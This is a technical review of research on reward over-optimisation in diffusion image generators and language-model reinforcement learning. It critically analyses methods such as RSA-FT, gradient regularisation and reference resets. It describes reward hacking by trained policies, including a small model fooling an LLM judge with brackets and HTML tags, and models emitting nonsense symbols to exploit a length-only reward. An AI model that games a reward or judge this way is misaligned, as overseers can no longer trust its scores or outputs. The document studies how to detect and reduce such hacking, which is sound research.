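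In the main runs, Kim and Sim used HPS as the training reward and held out PickScore and ImageReward. They tried four algorithms on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5), an older and fairly small generator: DRaFT with backpropagation through the last step only, AlignProp, ReFL and DRTune. They used only ReFL and DRTune, which they consider stable, on three larger generators, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and Flux.1-dev.

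The experiments kept the original weights fixed and trained LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to a network's layers. The rank, which determines an adapter's size, was 4 on SD1.5 and 64 on the larger generators. The SD1.5 runs had 2,500 updates with 32 images each, or 80,000 images in total. The runs on larger generators had 2,000 updates with 4 images each, or 8,000 in total.

Most of the evaluations used both the HPD prompts, which come from the same benchmark as the training prompts, and DrawBench, a separate collection.

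### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5

These are the HPD scores, with the score after ordinary training on the left of each arrow and the score with RSA-FT on the right:

| Algorithm | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
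| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.932 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 0.903 |

The clearest case is AlignProp, where ordinary training raised HPS by 1.36 points but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, while RSA-FT raised PickScore to 21.53. PickScore's developers fitted it with a formula like Bradley-Terry's, so a gap in score corresponds to a predicted preference. If every image's score changed by the average amount, people would choose the ordinary AlignProp image over the original generator's about 42% of the time, and the RSA-FT image about 73% of the time.

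However, ImageReward rose in this case, from −0.069 to 0.032, even without RSA-FT, so the two held-out metrics conflict on whether ordinary AlignProp training made the pictures worse. With the other three algorithms, both metrics rose on HPD without RSA-FT. On DrawBench, PickScore fell slightly with ordinary DRaFT (from 21.02 to 20.96) and AlignProp (to 20.98), and RSA-FT raised it to 21.12 and 21.51 respectively.

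Two of the ImageReward values in the table above come from Kim and Sim's ablation results, because their main table appears to contain errors. For DRTune with RSA-FT, the main table lists an ImageReward of 1.452, but both the ablation and the text give 0.903. The cause is probably a misplaced decimal point, since the actual gain is 0.061 and adding 0.61 to the starting score of 0.842 gives 1.452. The DrawBench results have a similar error, listing a gain of 0.63 where the scores differ by 0.063. For ReFL with RSA-FT, the main table lists 0.903 and the ablation 0.932. The ablation score implies a gain closer to the printed one.

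AlignProp's baseline scores also differ between the tables. The ablation table lists an HPS of 25.12 and a PickScore of 20.35, while the other table lists 24.93 and 20.21. This is probably another copying error, since the ImageReward is 0.032 in both tables and 25.12 is also AlignProp's HPS on DrawBench. In both tables, AlignProp's PickScore is below the original generator's 20.55.

### Results on larger generators

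The next table separates the effect of ordinary training from what RSA-FT added. The SDXL and SD3 figures are for HPD, and all gains are differences between raw scores.

| Generator and algorithm | HPS: ordinary training | HPS: RSA-FT adds | PickScore: ordinary training | PickScore: RSA-FT adds | ImageReward: RSA-FT adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, ReFL | +2.29 | +1.45 | +0.10 | +0.42 | +0.072 |
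| SDXL, DRTune | +3.44 | +1.38 | +0.22 | +0.16 | +0.113 |
| SD3, ReFL | +0.74 | +0.21 | −0.03 | +0.04 | +0.017 |
| SD3, DRTune | +0.83 | +0.55 | −0.07 | +0.08 | +0.050 |
| Flux, ReFL | +0.40 | +0.16 | +0.06 | +0.07 | +0.019 |
| Flux, DRTune | +0.23 | +0.26 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.035 |

The HPS and ImageReward gains printed for SD3 are misleading because they repeat those for SDXL. For ReFL on HPD, for example, the paper prints an HPS gain of 1.45, but the scores differ by only 0.21. Kim and Sim did not correct these gains or the figure of 1.452 in the version published at CVPR.

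On SD3, ordinary training lowered PickScore slightly, while RSA-FT scored 22.41 with both algorithms, almost the same as the original generator's 22.40. On DrawBench, RSA-FT did slightly better than the original, scoring 22.51 and 22.61 compared with 22.45. A PickScore gain of 0.08 corresponds to a predicted preference of about 52%, so the improvements on SD3 and Flux are close to negligible by this measure.

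The SD3 and Flux experiments were also mild tests of a defence against over-optimisation. Ordinary ReFL training raised HPS by only 0.7 points on SD3 and 0.4 on Flux, compared with 11.4 on SD1.5, so there may have been little reward hacking to prevent. We therefore can't tell from the small gains how RSA-FT would perform if developers trained these generators for much longer.

The best evidence that RSA-FT has some real effect is that PickScore favoured it in all ten pairs of generators Kim and Sim trained. If RSA-FT made no difference and each pair were an independent coin toss, that would happen about one time in a thousand. But Kim and Sim don't report repeating any run with a different random seed, so the size of the effect in any one pair is hard to judge.

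### Human judgements

Seventeen people compared pictures from SDXL and SD3 models trained by ReFL or DRTune, with and without RSA-FT. Across the four combinations of model and training method, they preferred the RSA-FT pictures in 57% to 65% of comparisons for visual quality and in 57% to 68% for the text criterion. Kim and Sim say the study is too small for definitive conclusions.

The paper doesn't report how many comparisons each person made. Distinguishing 57% from an even split with 95% confidence would take about 200 independent judgements, or 12 per person. Judgements by the same person or about the same picture are not independent, so more would be needed.

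Still, these results support RSA-FT. Human preference for it was at least 57% in every combination, while the PickScore gains on SD3 predict only 51% or 52%. The automatic metrics may not have captured an improvement that people could see. Kim and Sim noticed fewer malformed body parts and less distorted text in the images.

The study didn't include AlignProp, so it can't confirm the clearest case. It also compared RSA-FT only with ordinary reward training, so people may have preferred RSA-FT even if neither method improved on the original generators.

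### Each perturbation separately

Kim and Sim also tested the image and weight perturbations separately on SD1.5. These are the HPS and PickScore results on HPD:

| Algorithm | Neither | Image only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | 26.87 / 20.67 | 27.30 / 20.82 | 27.83 / 20.78 | 28.28 / 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 / 20.35 | 30.98 / 21.22 | 31.56 / 21.43 | 32.02 / 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 / 21.96 | 35.67 / 22.01 | 35.77 / 22.01 | 35.81 / 22.13 |
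| DRTune | 34.93 / 21.91 | 35.09 / 21.83 | 34.81 / 21.83 | 35.57 / 21.92 |

The paper's claim that each perturbation consistently improves all three metrics doesn't hold for DRTune. Each perturbation alone lowered PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83, and perturbing only the weights also lowered HPS. Perturbing only the image raised HPS while PickScore fell, which is the pattern the method is supposed to prevent. ImageReward rose in both cases, from 0.842 to 0.878 with the image perturbation and to 0.853 with the weight perturbation.

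Kim and Sim also describe a "clear synergistic effect" from using both perturbations. Synergy would normally mean that the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains. With AlignProp, the separate PickScore gains are 0.87 and 1.08, a sum of 1.95, but the combined gain is only 1.18, so the two perturbations seem to have largely the same effect. With DRaFT, the combined gain roughly equals the sum. Only ReFL and DRTune show a combined PickScore gain greater than the sum, and those gains are small enough that differences between runs could explain them.

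### Several rewards and drift from the original

Another set of runs included PickScore in the training reward, with and without a separate aesthetic score. RSA-FT again improved every reported metric. ImageReward, the only metric still held out from training, rose by 0.010 to 0.076.

Adding a second reward seems to have helped more than flattening did. With ordinary training on HPS and PickScore together, the ImageReward score reached 1.197 with ReFL and 1.217 with DRTune. Excluding the misprinted 1.452, each score is higher than the same algorithm reached with HPS alone and RSA-FT on any of the four generators. Liang and colleagues also recommend training on several rewards. In their experiments, generators trained only on GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects appear, often produced simplified pictures with missing backgrounds.

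Kim and Sim also measured how far each trained generator had drifted from the original. They used FID and KID, two measures of the difference between sets of images, where lower values mean less drift.

| Training | FID | KID |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 76.36 | 0.0513 |
| ReFL with RSA-FT | 48.70 | 0.0006 |
| DRTune | 88.82 | 0.0074 |
| DRTune with RSA-FT | 92.92 | 0.0099 |

RSA-FT reduced drift with ReFL but increased it slightly with DRTune, so it doesn't work simply by keeping the generator close to its starting point, as a KL penalty does. With ReFL, it gave a higher reward with much less drift, which would be impressive if the result holds up. But one of the figures may be wrong, because ordinary DRTune drifted further than ordinary ReFL as measured by FID, while ReFL drifted about seven times as far as measured by KID. A KID of 0.0051 for ReFL would remove the contradiction, so this could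 be another misplaced decimal point.

The drift measurements were meant to check fairness and safety, but they do so only indirectly, because how far a generator drifts overall does not determine whether it becomes more biased.

### Less over-optimisation or better optimisation?

RSA-FT raised the training reward in every comparison, so it may have helped mainly by training the generator more effectively. It would be more convincing as a defence against over-optimisation if it improved quality at the same training reward.

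The SD1.5 results allow a rough check. Across the original generator and the four ordinary training runs, each extra point of HPS went with about 0.14 more PickScore. If this relationship also holds for RSA-FT, its HPS gains predict most of its PickScore gains:

| Algorithm | HPS gain from RSA-FT | Predicted PickScore gain | Actual PickScore gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
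| AlignProp | 7.09 | 1.02 | 1.32 |
| ReFL | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| DRTune | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Better optimisation would account for about three-quarters of AlignProp's gain. This estimate is crude because it rests on five points and compares different algorithms, but it still shows that HPS was a fairly good guide to PickScore in these runs. For example, ordinary ReFL had a higher HPS than AlignProp with RSA-FT (34.95 against 32.02) and a higher PickScore (21.96 against 21.53).

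Results on the larger generators support RSA-FT somewhat better. On SDXL, ordinary ReFL training raised HPS by 2.29 points and PickScore by 0.10, while RSA-FT raised HPS by only 1.45 points but PickScore by 0.42. On SD3, ordinary training raised HPS but lowered PickScore, while RSA-FT raised both. A stronger version of ordinary training would not obviously produce the same results, although the SD3 differences are tiny.

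Kim and Sim's ordinary AlignProp run was also unusually weak. Wu and colleagues trained the same generator with the same algorithms for two hours on four A100 processors, using adapters of rank 128. They reported an HPS of 34.04 for AlignProp and 39.02 for DRaFT-LV, compared with 24.93 and 26.87 in Kim and Sim's runs. Even with RSA-FT, Kim and Sim's AlignProp score rose only to 32.02, still below Wu and colleagues' result. The two evaluations may not use exactly the same prompts, but the nine-point gap for AlignProp suggests that Kim and Sim's ordinary run had learned little.

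Exploding gradients are one possible cause. AlignProp often backpropagates through many denoising steps, and Clark and colleagues found that the gradient grows rapidly with the number of steps. When Wu and colleagues blocked the gradient at the denoising network's input, which does not flatten the reward, AlignProp reached a similar reward in about half as many updates. If RSA-FT also stabilised training, it could have produced a large gain without removing any exploits.

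Kim and Sim's account allows for a higher training reward. They argue that sharp directions in the reward lead updates into isolated regions that people don't like, so flattening could make optimisation more effective as well as safer. To distinguish this effect from ordinary stabilisation, they would need to stop both runs at the same HPS and compare the pictures. They report neither this comparison nor one with a KL penalty or early stopping.

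Clark and colleagues had already compared three simple defences in 2023. They trained with DRaFT-LV on HPS and used PickScore as the held-out metric. The first was to stop training early. The second was a KL penalty, which they approximated by the squared difference between the noise predictions of the trained and original generators in the last denoising step. The third, LoRA scaling, multiplied the finished adapters by a number below 1, which moves the generator partway back to the original.

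LoRA scaling worked best. It also needs only one training run, because developers can try different multipliers afterwards. Each strength of KL penalty needs its own run. RSA-FT roughly doubles the compute for each update, so to justify this it should at least outperform LoRA scaling at the same HPS.

Clark and colleagues also tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, in an aesthetic reward model. Dropout is related to flattening because the generator has to score well under many slightly different versions of the reward. Even with a dropout rate of 95%, the generator collapsed to near-identical pictures, so the exploit evidently didn't depend on a response that disappears when parts of the reward model are switched off.

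Fine-tuning methods can be compared at equal reward. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with an extra reward for keeping the whole set of generated images close to the original generator's, or for keeping it diverse. At matched reward, their method increased diversity by up to 29% and reduced drift by up to 12% compared with KL-regularised training, so a difference in training reward cannot explain these gains. They did not test RSA-FT, and more diversity does not guarantee better pictures.

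### How large are the perturbations?

Kim and Sim set both radii to 0.01. If the image radius is a Euclidean length, as their formula implies, a shift spread evenly over a 512 by 512 picture changes each colour value by only about 0.00001, roughly 1/350 of a brightness step. At 1024 by 1024, the resolution of the larger generators, the change is about 1/700 of a step. Real gradients aren't evenly spread, but a shift confined to 1% of the colour values would still change each of those values by only about 0.0001.

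Saving the picture as an 8-bit file would change it about a hundred times more than RSA-FT does. Rounding each value to the nearest step gives a typical error of 0.0011, and over the whole 512 by 512 picture these errors add up to a length of about 1, compared with RSA-FT's radius of 0.01. But rounding errors point in an essentially random direction, while RSA-FT moves against the gradient, and rounding typically moves the picture by only about 0.001 along that direction. Rounding would still destroy any exploit that needed all its colour values to be accurate to within a shift of 0.01.

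Visible defects, such as over-saturated colours or duplicated limbs, survive when someone saves the picture, and every picture within the radius would still contain them. Perturbing the image therefore can't expose a visible exploit by removing it and seeing whether the reward drops.

It could still have an indirect effect. If invisible pixel patterns dominate the reward's gradient, they might push the generator's weights in directions that also cause visible damage, and a tiny shift could disrupt those patterns. This is the most plausible version of Kim and Sim's explanation. It requires the reward's gradient to change substantially over a distance of 0.01. They could test this by comparing the gradients at the original and shifted images.

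Their search for the best radius raises further doubts. They trained SD3 with DRTune at three image radii and, separately, at three weight radii. The first and last rows are from the main experiment:

| Setting | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRTune | 31.31 | 22.33 | 1.162 |
| Image radius 0.1 | 31.20 | 22.245 | 1.171 |
| Image radius 0.01 | 31.50 | 22.402 | 1.196 |
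| Image radius 0.001 | 31.29 | 22.391 | 1.185 |
| Weight radius 0.1 | 31.65 | 22.39 | 1.182 |
| Weight radius 0.01 | 32.01 | 22.48 | 1.207 |
| Weight radius 0.001 | 31.56 | 22.40 | 1.189 |
| RSA-FT, both at 0.01 | 31.86 | 22.41 | 1.212 |

In theory, cutting the image radius from 0.01 to 0.001 should reduce the effect of flattening about tenfold. With the smaller radius, about 85% of the PickScore gain and two-thirds of the ImageReward gain remained, but none of the HPS gain did. Either the effect doesn't depend on the radius in the way the theory predicts, or differences between runs are as large as the gains. At a radius of 0.1, both HPS and PickScore were lower than with ordinary training, so RSA-FT is less tolerant of different radii than Kim and Sim suggest.

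The run with a weight perturbation of 0.01 also scored higher than the full method, by 0.15 on HPS and 0.07 on PickScore. If the weight-perturbation runs perturbed only the weights, adding the image perturbation lowered both scores. If they also perturbed the images, the run at 0.01 was a repeat of the full method, and the PickScore difference between the two runs is nearly as large as the full method's gain of 0.08.

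Kim and Sim evaluated the image radii on the same HPD test prompts and with the same three metrics as in their main results, so PickScore and ImageReward were not fully held out. The resulting bias is probably small because they chose among only three values, but the gains on SD3 are also small.

The weight perturbation is also small, but it is comparable in size to a training step. Prabhudesai and colleagues' adapters for the same generator have about 800,000 weights. With a learning rate of 0.00002, an AdamW update can change each weight by about 0.00002, which gives the whole update a length of about 0.018. If Kim and Sim's adapters are similar in size, the radius of their weight perturbation is a little over half the length of one update. A shift that small can't undo an exploit that took hundreds of updates to learn, but it might influence the direction of training if its effect accumulates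 over thousands of updates.

The numerical precision of the training software could also matter. Wu and colleagues kept the fixed parts of their system in half precision, a 16-bit format in which numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart. If a program stored the shifted image in this format, rounding would erase a change of 0.00001 in almost every colour value. The researchers also shrank each picture to 224 by 224 pixels before scoring it, which removes some of the fine detail that an invisible exploit would need.

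The size of the perturbation depends on how Kim and Sim implemented their formula. If their program limits the change in each colour value to 0.01, rather than the length of the whole shift, the perturbation could be nearly 900 times as large and change every value by two or three brightness steps. That would largely answer the usual objections to its size. Kim and Sim don't appear to have released the code that would settle this, and as of December 2026 there seems to be no independent replication or extension of RSA-FT.

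## Training experiments with language models and exploitable rewards

Maths problems have known answers, so researchers training language models on them can check directly whether a policy has improved, which was not possible in the image experiments. Ackermann and colleagues tested GR with three kinds of proxy reward: a language model acting as judge, a set of rules, and a learned reward model. GR had by far its largest effect with the judge. With learned reward models, it beat a KL penalty by a smaller margin, and on a summarisation task a tuned KL penalty seems to have done better.

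### A judge that brackets and tags could fool

The judge experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The policies were Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model judged both. The judge wrote a one-sentence verdict before giving its mark. The training reward was this mark, rescaled to run from 0 to 2, plus points for correct formatting.

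Without regularisation, the 0.5B policy fooled this judge with brackets and HTML tags. This may have worked because the judge's prompt used similar tags to separate the problem, the reply and the correct solution. A small model may struggle to tell where a reply full of new tags ends and the correct solution begins. The prompt's one worked example had a correct answer, which may also have made the judge lenient. Ackermann and colleagues did not test either explanation.

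The next table gives accuracy on test problems, measured against the answer key, for models trained with either a rule that checks the answer or the judge. The 0.5B figures are means and standard deviations over three runs, and each 1.5B figure comes from a single run.

| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1 ± 0.3% | 72.9% | 20.7 ± 3.8% | 1.9% |
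| KL penalty | 44.2 ± 1.2% | 72.4% | 24.2 ± 1.7% | 55.5% |
| GR | 56.2 ± 1.0% | 75.7% | 41.0 ± 2.8% | 67.8% |

GR also improved accuracy with the rule, so some of its advantage with the judge could come from better training in general. But at 1.5B, replacing the rule with the judge lowered accuracy by 71.0 points without regularisation, 16.9 with the KL penalty and only 7.9 with GR. General improvement can't explain why the drop was so much smaller with GR. Some of the remaining 7.9 points may be due to ordinary marking errors by the judge rather than reward exploitation.

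At 0.5B, the same replacement lowered accuracy by 31.4 points without regularisation, 20.0 with the KL penalty and 15.2 with GR. GR beat the KL penalty by 16.8 points with the judge and by 12.0 with the rule. So most of its lead with the judge probably reflects how much the KL penalty slowed learning, and only about 5 points reflect better resistance to the judge's errors. The team took the KL penalty strength of 0.05 from earlier experiments and did not tune it for maths. They didn't tune GR's strength either, but they tried two learning rates for GR, and the higher one helped.

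These are probably the best results for SAM-like training against reward hacking, because the maths runs used the setting in which GR is nearly the same as SAM. They also show that GR reduces hacking but does not eliminate it. Ackermann and colleagues titled the first version of their paper (February 2026) *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking*, and later changed "Prevents" to "Mitigates".

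The results don't establish that the bracket exploit sits on a narrow peak. Someone could test this by deleting one bracket or tag at a time from replies that fooled the judge and having the judge mark them again. If almost any collection of tags earns a high mark, the exploit is broad, and GR must have avoided it for some other reason.

### Rules for format and correctness

In the rule-based version of GSM8K, a correct answer was worth 2 points and formatting was worth up to 3. The formatting points were 0.5 for giving an integer, 1 for following the layout exactly, another 1 for following it when spacing was ignored, and 0.5 for matching tags. A wrong answer with perfect formatting could therefore earn more than a correct answer with no formatting points.

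The unregularised policy earned a slightly higher formatting reward than the GR policy but answered fewer questions correctly. Ackermann and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which the policy concentrates on the easier part of the reward. But over-optimisation would require a higher total reward as well as worse answers. With the 0.5B model, the unregularised policy's accuracy was 4.1 points lower, which reduced its average reward by about 0.08. If its formatting advantage was smaller than that, its total reward was also lower, and GR's benefit did not come from preventing over-optimisation.

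The low accuracy of 3.0% before training was probably due more to formatting than to maths, since a correct answer in the wrong place may not count. Much of what the small model learned in these runs may therefore have been how to present its answers.

On MATH, the harder set of competition problems, the team trained the 1.5B model with and without GR. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 57.6% with GR and to 54.8% without it. They then grouped the test problems by the model's initial accuracy on problems of the same topic and level:

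| Initial accuracy | GR, update 250 | GR, update 1,000 | No GR, update 250 | No GR, update 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 15.4 | 16.2 | 15.2 | 14.3 |
| 20–40% | 39.8 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| 40–60% | 57.9 | 58.7 | 57.7 | 56.2 |
| 60–80% | 75.7 | 76.5 | 76.2 | 73.9 |
| Over 80% | 87.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 87.9 |

Ackermann and colleagues say that the unregularised policy hacked the reward by focusing on the easiest problems. After update 250, the policy lost only 0.9 points on the hardest group. Its largest loss, 2.3 points, was on the second-easiest group. Only the easiest group improved, also by 0.9 points. This looks more like a general decline than a trade of hard problems for easy ones.

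Overfitting is a plausible alternative explanation. MATH has 7,500 training problems. With eight replies per problem and 1,024 replies per update, 1,000 updates go through the training set about 17 times. The policy could have kept improving on those problems while getting worse on new ones. Preventing this is the usual benefit of flat minima in supervised learning, and it would occur even if the reward were accurate. Comparing accuracy on the training and test problems would help decide between the two explanations.

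The team did not test a KL penalty on MATH. On GSM8K with the rule, the penalty left the 0.5B model clearly worse than training without regularisation. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a similar loss in its experiments on reward hacking with checkable answers. In one setting, increasing the penalty strength to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, averaged over ten seeds. The penalty lets the policy depart from the original model only according to reward, so if an honest answer and a hack both pass the checker, the ratio between them stays the same. This helps only if further training would otherwise have increased the proportion of hacks.

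### Learned reward models

For the AlpacaFarm experiments, GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, chose between pairs of replies to general instructions. Ackermann and colleagues fitted a reward model to its choices and trained Qwen 2.5 policies against that reward model. Afterwards, GPT-4.1 Nano compared each policy's replies to test prompts with reference replies. The policy's win rates were:

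| Policy size | Before reward training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Reference resets | GR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

GR had the highest win rate at every model size. Its most impressive result is at 3B, where it beat the KL penalty by 6.4 points, although each method was run only once. Extra tuning doesn't explain that lead, since the team lists one GR strength at that size and two KL strengths. At 0.5B, GR's lead of 1.1 points over resets is too small to mean much. If the test set had about 800 prompts, each of the two win rates would have a standard error of about 1.3 points.

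At 1.5B, the team repeated the whole procedure three times, including the initial fine-tuning, the reward model and the search for the best settings. The table above contains only the second repetition. These are all three:

| Training | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| Reference resets | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% |
| GR | 28.3% | 29.2% | 40.2% |

Results varied more between repetitions than between methods, but GR beat the KL penalty each time, by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points. Its advantage over resets is less certain, because resets scored 2.2 points higher in the third repetition, which had the most accurate reward model. Ackermann and colleagues infer that GR is especially useful when the reward model is weak. This is plausible because a better reward model leaves fewer errors to exploit, but three repetitions are very few for judging how the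 benefit varies.

After tuning at 1.5B, the team also used different learning rates, 0.000005 for GR and 0.000003 for the other methods. They chose each rate from the same three candidates, so the comparison is fair in that respect. However, GR's rate was the highest of the three, so its best rate may be higher still.

The team used early stopping, ending each run according to its win rate on training prompts, so even the "unregularised" policies had some protection against over-optimisation. The table therefore shows how good a policy each method produced before stopping, but not how badly that policy would have deteriorated if training had continued. Developers would most want to know about that deterioration if they had no trustworthy judge to tell them when to stop.

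Using GPT-4.1 Nano as both labeller and final judge is a reasonable way to detect whether the policy is exploiting errors in the reward model. The reward model is supposed to predict Nano's preferences, so the policy is exploiting its errors if the proxy reward rises while Nano's preference for the policy falls. But this design can't detect errors that the reward model learned from Nano. If Nano prefers a confident tone whether or not the content is right, the reward model will learn that preference, the policy will write more confidently, and the final win rate will go up. Ratings by people, or at least by an unrelated model, would be a better test. The policies could also write at most 106 tokens, so these runs provide little evidence about exploits that need long replies.

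### Reference resets in summarisation

On the TL;DR summarisation task, Ackermann and colleagues compared reference resets with an ordinary KL penalty. The gold reward model that labelled the training pairs also judged the policy's summaries against reference summaries. The team also tried resets with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on recorded preference pairs without a separate reward model. These are the win rates:

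| Model | Before reward training | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO with KL penalty and resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With GRPO, resets added 15.9, 7.9 and 16.1 points for the first three models. They made almost no difference to the fourth, which already had the highest win rate. Pythia 1B with resets beat the 2.8B model trained with an ordinary KL penalty.

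The benefit of resets does not seem to come just from weakening the penalty. In theory, five rounds at a strength of 0.3 lead to the same best policy as one long round at 0.06. When Ackermann and colleagues ran both, the proxy rewards were roughly equal after 1,200 updates, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. None of the other fixed strengths they tried matched resets either. Kim and Sim's image experiments lacked this comparison at equal proxy reward, which is good evidence that resets reduce over-optimisation and don't merely optimise the proxy better.

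The team also kept the original reference model but weakened the penalty in stages, dividing its strength by two in the second round, by three in the third, and so on. This worked better than a fixed penalty but not as well as resets. They attribute the remaining difference to the new reference model, which keeps the policy close to the good region it found in the previous round.

That explanation doesn't depend on flatness. Suppose the policy has already learned to write accurate summaries and now finds an exploit. A penalty tied to the original model discourages both behaviours, whereas a penalty tied to the current policy discourages only the new one. So resets might protect earlier progress even if the policy never reached a flat region. The fall in sharpness within each round fits the flatness explanation, but the controls don't distinguish between the two explanations.

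Resets did not consistently help DPO, whose results changed by −0.4, −1.4, +1.2 and +1.8 points. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that this is because DPO has no reward model and therefore no sharp reward peaks for resets to avoid. It could matter just as much that DPO learns from a fixed set of replies while GRPO keeps generating new ones, because a policy can only discover a new exploit by writing something new. Testing a version of GRPO that learns from fixed replies but keeps the reward model would help separate these explanations.

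### GR on the same task

The main TL;DR comparison doesn't include GR. However, Ackermann and colleagues used Pythia 1B on this task to check GR's two shortcuts, reusing replies and shifting only the network's main blocks. They trained one policy per setting:

| GR strength γ | Standard GR | Replies reweighted | New replies generated | All weights shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 48.7% | 52.2% | 53.0% | 48.9% |
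| 0.001 | 58.4% | 49.4% | 49.3% | 49.1% |
| 0.003 | 55.5% | 54.6% | 48.5% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 47.6% | 42.9% | 39.3% | 47.0% |

The best of these results, 58.4%, is 3.8 points below the 62.2% reached with a tuned KL penalty and almost 20 points below the 78.1% reached with resets. Both experiments used the same model, task and gold reward model, but the comparison isn't exact, because the team tried six strengths for the KL penalty and four for GR, and doesn't give the length of the GR runs. Still, GR seems to have been the weakest of the three methods on TL;DR, which casts doubt on it as a general replacement for the KL penalty, even though it usually came out ahead on AlpacaFarm.

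Generating new replies is the better-justified method, but it did worse than reusing the old ones at three of the four strengths. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to extra sampling noise, which can explain only part of it. GR's update combines the two gradients as $(1-c)\,g_1 + c\,g_2$, where $c = \gamma/\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$. If the two gradients come from separate sets of replies and each has noise of size 1, the combined noise is $\sqrt{(1-c)^2+c^2}$, which is about 0.8, 1.0, 3.6 and 13.5 for the four strengths in the table. With reused replies, most of the noise is common to both gradients and the total stays near 1, so new replies add substantial noise only at the last two strengths.

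This fits three of the four rows. New replies did better at the weakest setting, where they reduce the noise, and worse at the two strongest, where they add a lot of it. The exception is 0.001, where new replies scored 9.1 points lower even though the update is just the gradient at the shifted weights, which is no noisier than an ordinary gradient.

One explanation is that the 58.4% run was lucky, since it is about 9 points ahead of every alternative at the same strength. Without that row, standard GR averages 50.6%, reweighting 49.9% and shifting all the weights 49.8%, so the two shortcuts would make little difference.

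Alternatively, reusing the replies may be part of why GR works. SAM also works better when each small group of examples has its own shift. A shift computed from one set of replies is the approximate worst case for that set but not for a new one, so generating new replies could weaken the effect. If so, GR's benefit comes from making training less sensitive to the particular batch, and depends less on what nearby policies would write. Repeating the runs at 0.001 with several seeds would show which explanation is right.

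None of these experiments used a policy with more than 3 billion parameters. The judge was also small, and its tendency to reward brackets and tags may be limited to small models. A larger policy could find exploits that depend on the content of its replies instead of their formatting, and the results here give little indication of how well GR would work against them.

### Perturbing the reward model

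The closest follow-up is *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), by Ono, Ackermann and colleagues in the same Tokyo group. They shift the weights of the reward model instead of the policy's. They assume that hacking often happens because the reward model scores a reply on the wrong side of the group average, so that training makes a bad reply more likely. They therefore calculate how far the reward model would have to change to move a reply to the other side.

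Shifting every weight of the reward model would take too much memory, so they shift only its last layer, which turns a list of internal features $h$ into a score. Let $A_j$ be the amount by which reply $j$ scores above or below the group average, and $\bar h$ the group's average features. The smallest shift that reverses the sign of $A_j$ has length

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}.$$

Training then multiplies the reply's influence by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the shift to guard against. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and two replies both lie a distance of 2 from the average features. If the first scores 0.5 above the average, its $\Delta_j$ is 0.5/2 = 0.25 and it keeps 60% of its influence. If the second scores only 0.1 above the average, its $\Delta_j$ is 0.05 and its multiplier is −1. Ono and colleagues don't cut the multiplier off at zero, so training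 makes the second reply less likely even though it scored above average.

This method comes closer than GR to the real problem because it accounts for other rewards the designers might have ended up with. In tests on TL;DR and AlpacaFarm, it had the highest win rate in most settings. It still offers little protection against large, stable errors, since an exploit that scores far above the average keeps most of its influence unless its features are also very unusual. Ono and colleagues don't list GR among their comparison methods, so the results don't show which model's weights it is better to shift.

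### Evolution strategies and the conciseness reward

Qiu and colleagues tested whether evolution strategies, which average the reward over random noise in the policy's weights, are harder to hack than GRPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to give short answers, using the reward

$$R = -\,\big|\,\mathrm{len}(y)-\mathrm{len}(s)\,\big|,$$

where $y$ is the reply, $s$ is the shortest correct answer, and $\mathrm{len}$ counts characters. The reward ignores whether the reply is correct. There were only two training prompts, one asking for 3 + 5 and the other asking whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The shortest correct answer to the first is "8", so any single character earned full marks.

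Models trained with GRPO sometimes found this exploit and replied with short strings of nonsensical symbols. This happened in some runs without a KL penalty and in some with a penalty strength of 0.01. Qiu and colleagues tried ten penalty strengths between 0.01 and 1, and the exploit disappeared at higher values. Models trained with evolution strategies never used the exploit, even though they were trained without a KL penalty.

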